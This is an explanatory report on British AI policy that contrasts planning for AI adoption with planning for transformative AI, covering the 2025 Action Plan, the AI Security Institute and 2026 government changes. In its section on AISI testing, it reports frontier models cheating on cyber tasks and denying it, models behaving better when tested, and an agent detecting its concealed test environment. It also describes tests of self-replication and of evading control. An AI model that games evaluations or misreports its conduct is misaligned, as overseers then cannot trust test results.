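# UK AI strategy: planning for wider AI use or for transformative AI

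## What the two kinds of planning mean, and how British policy began

The United Kingdom's main strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) is the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Clifford, 2025). Ministers published its 50 recommendations, written by the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford, on 13 January 2025. The plan proposes to grow the economy by building data centres, training people, and getting AI tools into hospitals, schools and small firms. The government also runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most capable AI models for dangers.

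Twenty-one months later, on 12 October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, used different language. In a speech at Imperial College London, he spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, still promised more productive businesses and more time for care workers, much as Clifford had. But he also said that human beings must remain in charge of machines, a promise that would seem unnecessary for office software.

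A government that expects useful AI tools to spread through the economy over a decade needs different plans from one that expects AI to reason better than its officials within a few years. British ministers have talked about both futures. Working out which one they have planned for requires defining the terms, then looking at commitments, spending and law.

### The terms

Adoption, also called diffusion, is the spread of existing AI tools through firms, public services and households. Its gains arrive gradually. A hospital that buys software to help read chest X-rays is adopting AI. Adoption can continue even if the software doesn't improve, and the main obstacles are procurement, data and training.

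Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy, security and government on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or larger. Keir Starmer's government used the term when it made Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, the Prime Minister's AI adviser. It asked her to "prepare for the impacts of transformative AI" and to help unlock its benefits, according to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*.

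Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for whether AGI has arrived, which makes it hard for ministers to commit to acting when it does. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task. Both terms describe what AI can do, whereas "transformative" describes its effect on a country. Cheap AI that fell well short of AGI might still greatly change office work, and AGI might change little for some years if firms were slow to use it.

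Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement, so that each gain speeds the next. The main consequence for planners is that they would have less warning. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Researchers at the AI Security Institute study capabilities that could contribute to either, including how well AI systems can do AI research by themselves, copy themselves and evade attempts to control them.

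In this report, "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "Preparedness" means the plans, money, institutions and legal powers that a state puts in place before a severe or very rapid change caused by AI.

### Four checks

Four questions help to tell planning for adoption from planning for transformative AI. They are this reference's own yardstick, not an official test.

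1. What pace of AI progress do the planners assume?
2. Do they name events that would trigger action?
3. What money goes to severe cases?
4. What legal powers exist to act?

The pace of AI progress that a strategy assumes should count as evidence of its kind of planning only where a later part of the plan would make no sense without that assumption. Almost any AI strategy mentions astonishing progress, and doing so doesn't commit it to any particular policy. For example, Clifford expected rapid progress to continue, but he also argued that his programme would be worthwhile if progress slowed.

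A trigger is an event that officials name in advance, together with what they will do when it happens. It might be a test result, a jump in unemployment or an attack on the power grid. Without a trigger, whoever is in charge at the time has to decide whether the situation has become serious, probably while companies and allied governments argue that it hasn't.

Data centres are worth having whether AI advances slowly or quickly, so spending on them is weak evidence of which future their funders expect. A standing crisis team for loss of control of AI, or a reserve fund for sudden mass unemployment, would look wasteful if AI advanced slowly, so this report counts that kind of spending as evidence of planning for transformative AI.

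Legal powers take the longest to acquire because Parliament has to legislate for them. They include powers to demand information about a model, require tests before release, or halt a release. Expert advice cannot replace these powers. AISI has plenty of expertise, but Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that it cannot compel companies to engage with it.

Governments keep some emergency plans secret, so the four checks can miss plans that ministers have not published.

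Suppose, for example, that the Treasury sets aside £1 billion over five years to retrain workers whose jobs AI changes. A planner who expects gradual adoption would spend £200 million a year. At £2,000 a course, that would train 100,000 people a year, most of them learning to use AI tools in their existing trades. Employers would help choose the courses, and evaluators would report after the third year. This plan resembles Clifford's recommendation on lifelong skills, which is based on the view that AI will replace some jobs, augment many and create an unknown number.

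A planner who takes transformative AI seriously has the same £1 billion, but must allow for the possibility that the work a course prepares someone for will be gone by the time they finish. This planner spends £100 million a year on courses and holds £500 million in reserve. The plan lists events that would release the reserve, such as a fall of a tenth in office employment within six months, or tests showing that AI systems can finish month-long office projects unaided. Ministers also ask Parliament now for the power to pay displaced workers a temporary income, so that payments can start within weeks if they are needed.

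Either planner can guess wrong. If AI spreads slowly, the reserve goes unused and 250,000 people miss a course. If it moves fast, the adoption planner has trained half a million people for a labour market that no longer exists, and has to improvise an emergency budget. A government could also combine the two designs by adding a trigger and a smaller reserve to the ordinary programme. British policy could therefore count as both kinds of planning, provided it really includes preparations for transformative AI.

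### From the 2021 strategy to the Action Plan

The UK government expressed concern about extreme AI before the Action Plan. In the *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, ministers said they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system whose aims differ from those people intend it to have. This statement appears near the end of the governance chapter, just before a paragraph on deepfakes, misinformation and attacks on infrastructure.

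Two of that chapter's ten actions responded to this concern. Officials were to coordinate work across departments on assessing long-term AI risks, and to work with defence, national security and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic ones. Neither action has a stated budget or date, although the same list gives a deadline of early 2022 for a policy paper on regulation. Since 2018 ministers had preferred to leave AI to the existing regulators of each sector, and in 2021 they reopened that choice without settling it. They did mention one power they meant to use, under the National Security and Investment Act, against "a small number of potentially concerning actors". Measured by the four checks, the passage on AGI contains only a stated concern and a promise to watch the pace of progress more closely, with no specified event that would trigger action.

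Rishi Sunak, the Conservative Prime Minister from 2022 to 2024, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023. On 26 October that year he announced an AI Safety Institute to address the concern, and he launched it on 2 November at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. According to Ritchie, the summit briefly made Britain the leader of a cooperative effort that included the European Union, the United States, India and even China.

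Some of that effort lasted. The institute went on to convene more than 100 experts for the International AI Safety Report, with an advisory panel nominated by over thirty governments (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026, *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*). Sunak's effort gave the government knowledge and contacts, but the institute had no authority over the companies whose models it tested.

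Labour, then in opposition, offered to supply that authority. *Kickstart economic growth*, a chapter of its 2024 election manifesto, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The promise covered only developers at the frontier, not every business that uses AI, and it was a single clause in a chapter about growth. The same chapter promised easier planning permission for data centres and a new office to speed up regulators' approvals.

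After Labour won, it acted on growth first. Peter Kyle, the new Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, commissioned Clifford to write the AI Opportunities Action Plan in July 2024, and later called this one of his first acts in the job. Kyle presented the plan in January 2025 in a written statement, which UK Parliament published as *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). He wrote, "We have led the world on AI safety", and said the country now had a responsibility to lead in seizing AI's opportunities as well. A month later he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The promised law had not appeared by the summer of 2026, when Ritchie was urging the next Prime Minister to deliver it.

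By then, events had strengthened Ritchie's case. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software, and the Chancellor had told banks to prepare for a major security event. Anthropic's executives decided who would get early access to the model. As Ritchie stresses, AISI could examine it, but the British government had no formal say in its rollout.

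### Who holds the AI brief since July 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026 and rearranged the departments within days. Kyle left the government, and Narayan, until then a junior minister at DSIT, became Minister for Artificial Intelligence on 20 July. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists him as attending cabinet, meaning he sits in its meetings without being a full member. On taking the post, he said nations had "a narrow window" to shape AI or be shaped by it. Kyle had used the same phrase in January 2025 about securing a British stake in the technology, so it is hard to tell from the phrase which future a minister has in mind.

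Burnham also abolished DSIT. Science and innovation moved to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while digital government and online safety moved to the culture department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet lists AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI as responsibilities of the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government.

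A new AI Taskforce is responsible for directing the strategy. Its chair, Lord Vallance, was the government's chief scientific adviser during the Covid-19 pandemic and reports directly to the Prime Minister. The UK government's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, gives the Taskforce a remit to transform public services and promote growth, and cites the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce as its model. The Taskforce is therefore modelled on an emergency body, but its remit is to widen AI use. The remit as described does not include severe risk, though a press release is a weak guide to what the Taskforce will do.

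AISI "is part of the Cabinet Office", according to its official GOV.UK page. The fact sheet of 22 July also names the Cabinet Office as the institute's new parent, but other published accounts differ. The institute's own website still lists DSIT, and the Taskforce announcement of 24 July names the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), another of Burnham's creations. The OPMC is easy to confuse with the Cabinet Office because it combines the Prime Minister's office with core Cabinet Office functions. The cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, runs the OPMC, as Markson reported in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (2026).

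Narayan works across two departments. According to his official profile, the UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, his business department role includes data centre zones, Sovereign AI (the effort to build up British AI companies and computing power) and adoption across the economy. His Cabinet Office role includes AI strategy, the Taskforce and AISI. This puts much of the work of carrying out the Action Plan in a different department from AISI, which tests AI for danger.

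In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop, writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, calls the break-up a mistake. She argues that DSIT was able to consider AI as a whole, that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and that the AI minister now lacks a united department behind him. Neither of his two departments has the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's online services and now includes its in-house AI developers. Dunlop adds that the service struggled to change Whitehall when it was in the Cabinet Office, so being at the centre of government does not guarantee influence over other departments.

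Her objections apply mainly to adoption, which depends on patient coordination between departments. The move may help with severe risk, because a dangerous test result would reach the Prime Minister anyway and can now do so more directly.

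## The Action Plan and the case for adoption

Clifford sorted his 50 recommendations into three parts. Thirty deal with foundations, meaning computing power, data, skilled people and regulation. Nineteen deal with getting AI into public services and firms. Only one, probably the most ambitious, deals with British companies at the frontier. In the government response, published the same day as the plan, ministers agreed to 47 recommendations outright and to two in part. On the remaining one, copyright reform, they pointed to a consultation.

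### Foundations

The largest item is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Britain has a group of publicly funded supercomputers, the AI Research Resource, which academics and small companies can use. Clifford asked ministers to expand it at least 20-fold by 2030. He argued that the cost would rise far less than 20-fold, because he expected a pound spent on AI chips in 2030 to buy eight times as much computing. On that assumption, spending on chips would rise about 2.5-fold.

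Clifford noted that the leading models of 2024 used 10,000 times as much computing power in training as those of 2019, and he thought similar growth likely by 2029. If he is right, a public computing resource that grows 20-fold over roughly the same years will be about 500 times smaller relative to the frontier than it was at the start. It could still train several useful scientific models a year, which is what he wanted it for, but it could not give the state a frontier model.

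Clifford expected private companies to own most of the data centres that Britain needs. To attract them, he proposed AI Growth Zones, areas where builders get faster planning decisions and help with electricity. Ministers chose Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first. They wanted a data centre there that would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to 500.

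Seven recommendations concern data, chiefly a National Data Library that would open public data sets to researchers. Nine concern talent. Clifford wanted tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030, a scholarship scheme as prestigious as the Rhodes, and a headhunting team in government to recruit a few elite researchers. The last eight concern regulation and safety. One is for ministers to keep funding the AI Security Institute, and most of the others are for existing regulators to do more to help innovation.

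### Adoption and homegrown AI

Clifford's method for public services is "Scan, Pilot, Scale". In the scanning stage, officials track what AI can do and match it to problems in their own field. In the pilot stage, a small team quickly builds or buys a prototype, tests it and publishes the results. In the scaling stage, pilots that worked get central funding and senior support to expand nationally. Clifford complained that good projects in earlier efforts stayed small and never left the organisation that started them.

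Much of this depends on procurement. Clifford wanted officials to be able to spend small sums on pilots with little paperwork, with more checks for larger contracts, and to pay start-ups for each round of a competition they get through. He pointed to an NHS fund that gave £21 million to twelve imaging networks, covering 66 hospital trusts, for AI that helps to read scans. He also wanted the state to pay its AI specialists at least 75% of the private-sector rate, citing *Governing in the Age of AI*, a 2024 report from the Tony Blair Institute, the former Prime Minister's think tank. The measures for private firms are gentler: an industrial strategy, help for small businesses, and "sector champions", industry figures who draw up adoption plans for fields such as finance and life sciences.

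Recommendation 50, the only one in the third part, calls for a state unit to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI. Clifford argued that the leading companies are so far ahead that investors alone won't fund a British challenger. His models were Japan's industry ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s. The unit could buy shares in companies, find them sites for data centres, offer them valuable public data and introduce them to the security services. In exchange, it should get Britain a share of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI is governed.

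### The asymmetric bet

Clifford defended the whole programme as an "asymmetric bet". The argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody knows what AI will look like in ten years, but experts on balance expect rapid progress to continue.
2. If progress slows, Britain will still benefit from using today's best systems, and from the infrastructure and skills it has paid for.
3. If progress continues, a country with a stake in advanced AI will help to shape science, technology and work, and a country without one will see others take those decisions.
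4. Investing too little is therefore riskier than investing too much.

If the second and third premises both hold, the odds of rapid progress hardly matter. To use invented figures, a programme that costs £10 billion and returns £15 billion if AI stalls and £200 billion if it doesn't pays off either way. If it returned only £5 billion when AI stalls, it would be a gamble, though still a good one on average if rapid progress has more than about a 3% chance. This reasoning has a weakness, because a large enough return in the fast case would justify almost any spending.

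The second premise is more convincing for adoption than for data centres, which might be half empty, or for shares in companies that were trying to reach the frontier of AI when it stopped advancing.

The third premise is that a stake brings influence. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent, Alphabet, is American. Britain had no formal say in the release of Mythos. Clifford proposes that the new unit bargain for influence in return for its help. That may work with a start-up that needs the money, but companies already at the frontier need Britain less.

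Clifford considered a future in which AI stalls and one in which it advances and countries compete over the gains, but not one in which AI advances and the results are bad for Britain even if it owns a share of the industry. The plan has no contingency for mass job loss, beyond asking that workers have enough chances to retrain, and none for losing control of AI. Clifford did ask the government to clarify quickly how it would regulate frontier models, but the boldest new legal power he described would loosen rules. If regulators proved too cautious, a central body might license AI trials that override their regulations, and take on the liability.

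Yet Clifford also forecast that, at the pace of the previous five years, AI would be "a dominant factor in economic performance and national security" by 2029. Taken seriously, that is a forecast of something close to transformative AI within five years. Only recommendation 50, on building national champions at the frontier, clearly depends on it, since a state has little reason to build them if the frontier will soon stop mattering. The rest of the timetable makes no allowance for such a change by 2029. The targets for compute and for AI professionals are both set for 2030. Ministers gave themselves until autumn 2027 to help universities expand their AI courses, and a student who began a three-year degree that autumn would graduate in 2030.

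The Action Plan is best read as a growth plan that would also bring benefits if AI becomes transformative and things go well.

### Where the £400 billion came from

Clifford wrote that adoption could add £400 billion to the UK economy by 2030. He cited *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), a report that Google commissioned from Public First, a research and polling company. Google's managing director for the UK and Ireland wrote the foreword. Public First stated that the estimates were its own and that Google had not endorsed them or supplied extra data for them.

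Public First began with an American government database that breaks about 800 occupations into 17,000 tasks. It used a large language model to estimate how likely AI was to cut the time for each task by at least half. It weighted the tasks by their importance to each job, added up the share of work that AI could automate, and used American employment and wage figures to scale the result to broad sectors. Then it matched American occupations to British ones.

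This estimate is based on an AI model's judgement in 2023 of what AI might do, not on timing workers. The report also assumed that the full economic effect would take 10 to 20 years, which means 2033 at the earliest, and the published method doesn't explain how much of it should arrive by 2030. Bdaily's *Artificial intelligence to boost UK economy by £400bn* (2023) noted that the estimate left out the impact on some jobs and businesses. The Action Plan presented this figure for potential value as an amount by which AI "could grow the UK economy".

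The government has since used more cautious estimates. According to Koopman's City AM article *Budget 2026* (2026), the Treasury cited OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Public First equated its £400 billion with annual growth of 2.6%. The two measures are not quite the same, but the top of the OECD range is half of Public First's figure and the bottom is less than a sixth of it.

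### What ministers have delivered

On 29 January 2026 the government published a progress report and an online dashboard. Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, wrote that it had "met 38 of the 50 actions". The official summary is worded slightly differently, saying that the government had met its *commitments* on 38 actions.

The difference matters because many of the commitments were small. Ministers gave the same reply to six of the seven data recommendations, that DSIT would "explore how it will take forward this recommendation". Clifford asked for a service to spread successful pilots across the country, and ministers promised to "scope" one, which an official could do by writing a paper. The government counts 38 out of 50 commitments as met, but the progress report does not define "met", and the count is a poor guide to how much of Clifford's programme exists.

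The technology trade body techUK welcomed the report, but noted in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) that many of the actions closest to real-world impact were still in progress, including scaling pilots nationally and helping small firms. The law firm Lewis Silkin graded the result "a solid C" in its *AI report card update* (2026) and found that ministers had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

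Some of the results are solid. According to the government's infographic, public AI compute rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs (billion billion calculations a second) between 2024 and 2025. The rise came mainly from big new machines such as Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in July 2025. The 2025 figure is 5% of the 2030 target of 420 exaFLOPs. AI now assists with a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. The numbers elsewhere are much smaller. For example, a tool that writes meeting minutes was supporting 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities. Companies working with the government had delivered a million free AI courses, though the number of courses is weak evidence of what anyone learned.

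Ministers had designated five Growth Zones, in Oxfordshire, the North East, Lanarkshire, and North and South Wales. They credited the zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, but the progress report listed moving from "designation to delivery" as work still to do. Electricity is an obvious obstacle. Ministers offered discounts on it in Scotland and the North East, placed the North Wales zone near planned small nuclear reactors, and set up a unit to arrange power and planning permission, but they gave no dates for connecting the zones to the grid. Nine months later, HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) conceded that the national grid "has not kept pace with demand". That statement is about the whole country and doesn't show how much time any particular zone has lost.

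Kendall had lowered expectations the day before the progress report came out, telling a Bloomberg event that Britain was securing its own AI capability but "shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on the number or size of its data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* This was sensible, and Clifford had never proposed such a race. But the aims for homegrown AI had also shifted. Clifford wanted national champions at the frontier, while the progress report referred to companies that lead the world in "critical parts of the AI value chain", which could include a firm that makes one component very well.

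The funding fits the smaller aim. When the plan appeared, the Open Data Institute's *Can the AI Opportunities Action Plan deliver?* criticised the lack of detail on funding. The 2025 Spending Review then allocated more than £2 billion to the plan, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, including up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit. The unit's investment fund, which James Wise of the venture capital firm Balderton Capital was to chair, was due to begin its main phase in April 2026. The unit's £500 million, spread over several years, is about a twelfth of the £6 billion that British AI companies raised from investors in 2025 alone. The companies named in the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* include Twig, which uses automated laboratories to design microbes, and Odyssey, which builds AI that learns to predict how the world behaves.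 They may do well, but they are specialised start-ups, far from the champions Clifford had in mind.

Ministers kept adding to the programme during 2026. In June they announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware (UK government, *A decisive shift to power British AI*). It includes £750 million for a national supercomputer, of which £150 million is promised for novel chips from start-ups and British firms. The same month, they announced a £200 million fund to help businesses train staff and adopt AI (Computer Weekly, *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption*, 2026). The October Budget added £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, along with chip design in Edinburgh and an AI training centre in Manchester (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). These growth measures were a smaller part of the package than security.

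### How far AI has spread

Kendall said she wanted to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, and Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, took up the same goal. The best evidence on progress comes from repeated business surveys by the Office for National Statistics. Among firms with at least ten staff, the share using AI rose from around 12% in September 2023 to around 35% in June 2026.

Most of this use is shallow. The average adopter used 1.4 kinds of AI technology in 2023 and 1.6 in 2026. Only a tenth of adopters, or three to four in every hundred firms, reported using AI extensively. In information and communication, 58% of businesses used AI, compared with 13% in construction.

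Other surveys give very different totals. Technopolis and IFF Research surveyed 3,500 businesses for the government between February and May 2025, and Technopolis reported that 16% used AI and 80% had no plans to. *Major jump in tech adoption*, from the Institute for Social and Economic Research, describes an online survey of 668 businesses in early 2026 in which about half of small and medium-sized firms used AI. The ONS cites American research in which 71% of British firms used AI, and explains that the researchers asked senior executives, who tend to count any use anywhere in the company. Anyone quoting a single adoption rate for Britain should probably say who answered the survey.

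On the G7 ambition, the ONS cites Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis figures showing that about 36% of British workers used AI in their jobs in early 2026. This was a higher share than in France, Germany or Italy but below the 43% in the United States.

There is little sign yet of large effects on jobs. Among businesses using AI to improve their operations, 63% told the ONS that AI had not changed their headcount, while 6% said AI had reduced it and 1% said AI had increased it. AI's effect on productivity is less clear. The Treasury reported, without crediting AI, that productivity grew by more than 2% in 2025, which is high by recent British standards. So few firms use AI extensively that it is unlikely to have been the main cause.

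These figures describe ordinary diffusion and are relevant to the second premise of Clifford's bet, that AI would bring large benefits even if progress slowed. Today's tools are spreading, but the benefits he expected have not yet appeared in national statistics. They may just be late, since new technologies often take years to raise output because firms have to reorganise around them first.

### Is the programme techno-solutionist?

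Critics call programmes like this one techno-solutionist, meaning that they treat social and political problems as ones software can solve. Critics could point to Starmer's foreword to the government response, in which he wrote that AI could cut NHS waiting lists by scheduling appointments better and that it could spot potholes. Neither use would provide more surgeons or road repair crews.

The ONS findings partly support the critics. Firms that struggle to adopt AI often cite a lack of expertise, and well-managed firms are more likely to adopt it. AI may therefore most help organisations that already work well, while a hospital with old computers and too few staff might gain the least.

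Clifford has a reasonable answer. He proposed that ministers try AI on a small scale, evaluate it, publish the results and expand only what worked, and nine of his recommendations are about people's skills. A better-run appointment system is also worth having while surgeons are in training. But the evidence is weak, because most of the gains the government has published are time savings, such as cutting the time it takes to spot fraud risks by 80%, or pulling the key facts from a planning document in two minutes. Before any expansion, a proper evaluation would also have to establish whether these savings make patients healthier or lead councils to build more houses.

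*The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published by the software consultancy Scott Logic within days of the launch, made a different complaint. It welcomed some of the investments but found the plan upbeat and "rather silent on the risks". Clifford could fairly reply that Kyle had asked him for a plan about opportunities and that Britain already had an institute to study the dangers, though the strength of that reply depends on how much power the institute has to act on its findings.

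## The AI Security Institute: what it tests and what it cannot compel

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers decides whether AISI may test it. AISI's researchers want access before release, while there is still time to fix any problems they find. They don't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. Kyle told them to test both kinds of model.

If every American company refused access to its models, the AI Security Institute (AISI) could still test open ones. Its researchers found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI could therefore estimate what the best models had been able to do about half a year before, but that would be too late to warn anyone.

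### From test to minister

AISI tests models' cyber abilities with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text, and with longer simulations, in which it has to chain many steps together as a real intruder would. When Anthropic let AISI examine Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the institute reported continued improvement on the exercises and significant improvement on the simulations. According to PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network.

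In chemistry and biology, researchers ask models to write laboratory procedures and compare the results with those of PhD-level experts. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its autonomy tests cover simplified versions of AI research and self-replication, along with the skills that more dangerous abilities would build on. Passing a simplified test doesn't mean a model could do the same in the real world, where people may be trying to stop it. AISI also tests safeguards, such as a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, by trying to get round them.

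The developer sees the findings so that it can strengthen the model before release. Ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, use them too. Existing regulators are also meant to draw on them, according to a government answer in the House of Lords that Westminster Brief recorded in January 2026. Some results reach the public quickly. In April 2026 the government cited AISI's work on Mythos in an open letter to business leaders about cyber threats (Wired-Gov, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026).

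A bad test result does not automatically trigger any action. For example, AISI might find that a new model gave useful help to someone making a pathogen, while the developer thought the help was no better than a textbook. AISI could argue its case, and ministers could call the chief executive or warn the public, but the company could still release the model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or action when the company's safety assessment differs from the state's.

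Money is less of a problem. Ministers announced an extra £120 million for the institute in October 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) cites a larger sum of £500 million in that month's Budget, but this covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier testing. A Cabinet Office spokesperson called AISI the "best-funded, best-resourced" body of its kind in the world, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

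Parliament has had trouble getting access to AISI. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, asked in July 2026 for a meeting with AISI to gather evidence for the committee's inquiry into AI and work. In a letter headed *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained on 7 September that the request had gone unconfirmed until that week, and that AISI had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Scheduling failures are common in Whitehall, but MPs' questions are one of the few outside checks on AISI, because it has no legal duties over AI companies that a court or an auditor could check.

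### From "Safety" to "Security"

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. He also wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which other programmes in his department would handle.

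One objection is that bias can do serious harm even when no criminal or foreign state is involved. If a model wrongly flags thousands of benefit claims as fraudulent, people can lose their income whether or not officials call it a security problem. Kyle answered that other officials were working on bias, but that division of labour is fair only if they are as well equipped as AISI.

A second objection, which matters more for severe risk, is that "security" suggests an enemy, and a model could escape human oversight without one. The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, had put both safety and security within its scope. Kyle still addressed this danger in his letter, citing the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. AISI kept its autonomy tests, and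 in January 2026 a member of the Lords quoted its warning that the worst case was "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The renaming moved the institute away from everyday harms, so if anything it left AISI more focused on the risks of transformative AI.

### How fast the cyber results are improving

AISI's best-known measurement is the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Testers give a model tasks of many lengths and look for the length at which its success rate falls below a chosen threshold. A model that succeeds half of the time on four-hour tasks might succeed nine times out of ten only on one-hour tasks, so two teams with different thresholds can report different lengths for the same model.

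The growth rate is less sensitive to that choice. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update*, that by AISI's measurements, published in May, the length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above the trend. AISI's earlier estimate was eight months, but it had fallen below five by February 2026, according to Woollacott (2026) in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster.

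If the doubling time is *d* months, the length grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. For a model that starts with one-hour tasks, this gives:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 hours | 8 hours |
| 5 months | 5.3 hours | 28 hours |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours |

Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference within two years. By then, a model could do a day's work unaided at the slowest rate in the table, and eight working days' worth at the fastest. Such rapid growth also makes legal powers hard to time. If a bill took eighteen months to draft and pass while task lengths doubled every five months, models could handle tasks twelve times as long as those its drafters had in mind by the time the law took effect.

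The measure is useful but narrow evidence about transformative AI. Cyber tasks have a clear end, because the model either gets into the system or doesn't, and it can usually try again easily. Much programming and some AI research share these features, but nursing and running a court don't. The trend is therefore better evidence of whether AI could speed up its own development than of whether it could soon run a hospital, and it doesn't show how quickly firms will adopt AI.

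The tests can also mislead. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI found cheating on cyber tasks by all five frontier models it checked, and that most of them would not admit it when asked. If testers miss the cheating, scores overstate the skill being tested, although the ability to get round rules is itself a concern. Tests could also make models look safer than they are, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. AISI put an agent called OpenClaw inside a sealed test environment and tried to hide where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name. In July 2026 a model misbehaved in one of the institute's own tests, and AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published its findings.

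### When access depended on Washington

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. According to AJ Bell, the Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. The Astra test was evidence that OpenAI was cooperating, but the newspaper's report was about Anthropic.

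On 25 September news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the White House's reason as "Because they're American companies". The White House also wanted to make sure the systems were secure before anyone shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

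The model at issue was Claude Mythos 5.1, and the companies did not object to the request, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report that cites Politico. The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Anthropic was again free to share its models early, and in December it still described its work with AISI as an important collaboration.

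The gap lasted only a few weeks, but its cause is worrying. The American government interrupted British testing without needing a law, by asking Anthropic to limit access. If a dangerous model had come out that month, Britain would have had to learn about it from the company, from the American government or from the first people it harmed. In the same month, the chair of the Commons science committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough, in a letter that UK Parliament published.

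A British law would help up to a point. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a company would then have to weigh losing its British customers against a request from the White House. But as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes, American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. A condition on sales would not cover a model that a company used only inside its own laboratories in California.

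### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's starkest warning was about models used inside laboratories. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's directors, sent it to Burnham as a four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The next day, before his office published the letter, Burnham read two passages aloud to a committee of MPs and called for international agreement that humans must stay in control.

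The first passage, from the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), says that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models" and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. It says it is "highly uncertain" how far this process will go, including whether it could reach recursive self-improvement. The second passage gives the directors' conclusion. They were again "highly uncertain", but believed that on the current course capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", with potentially serious harm.

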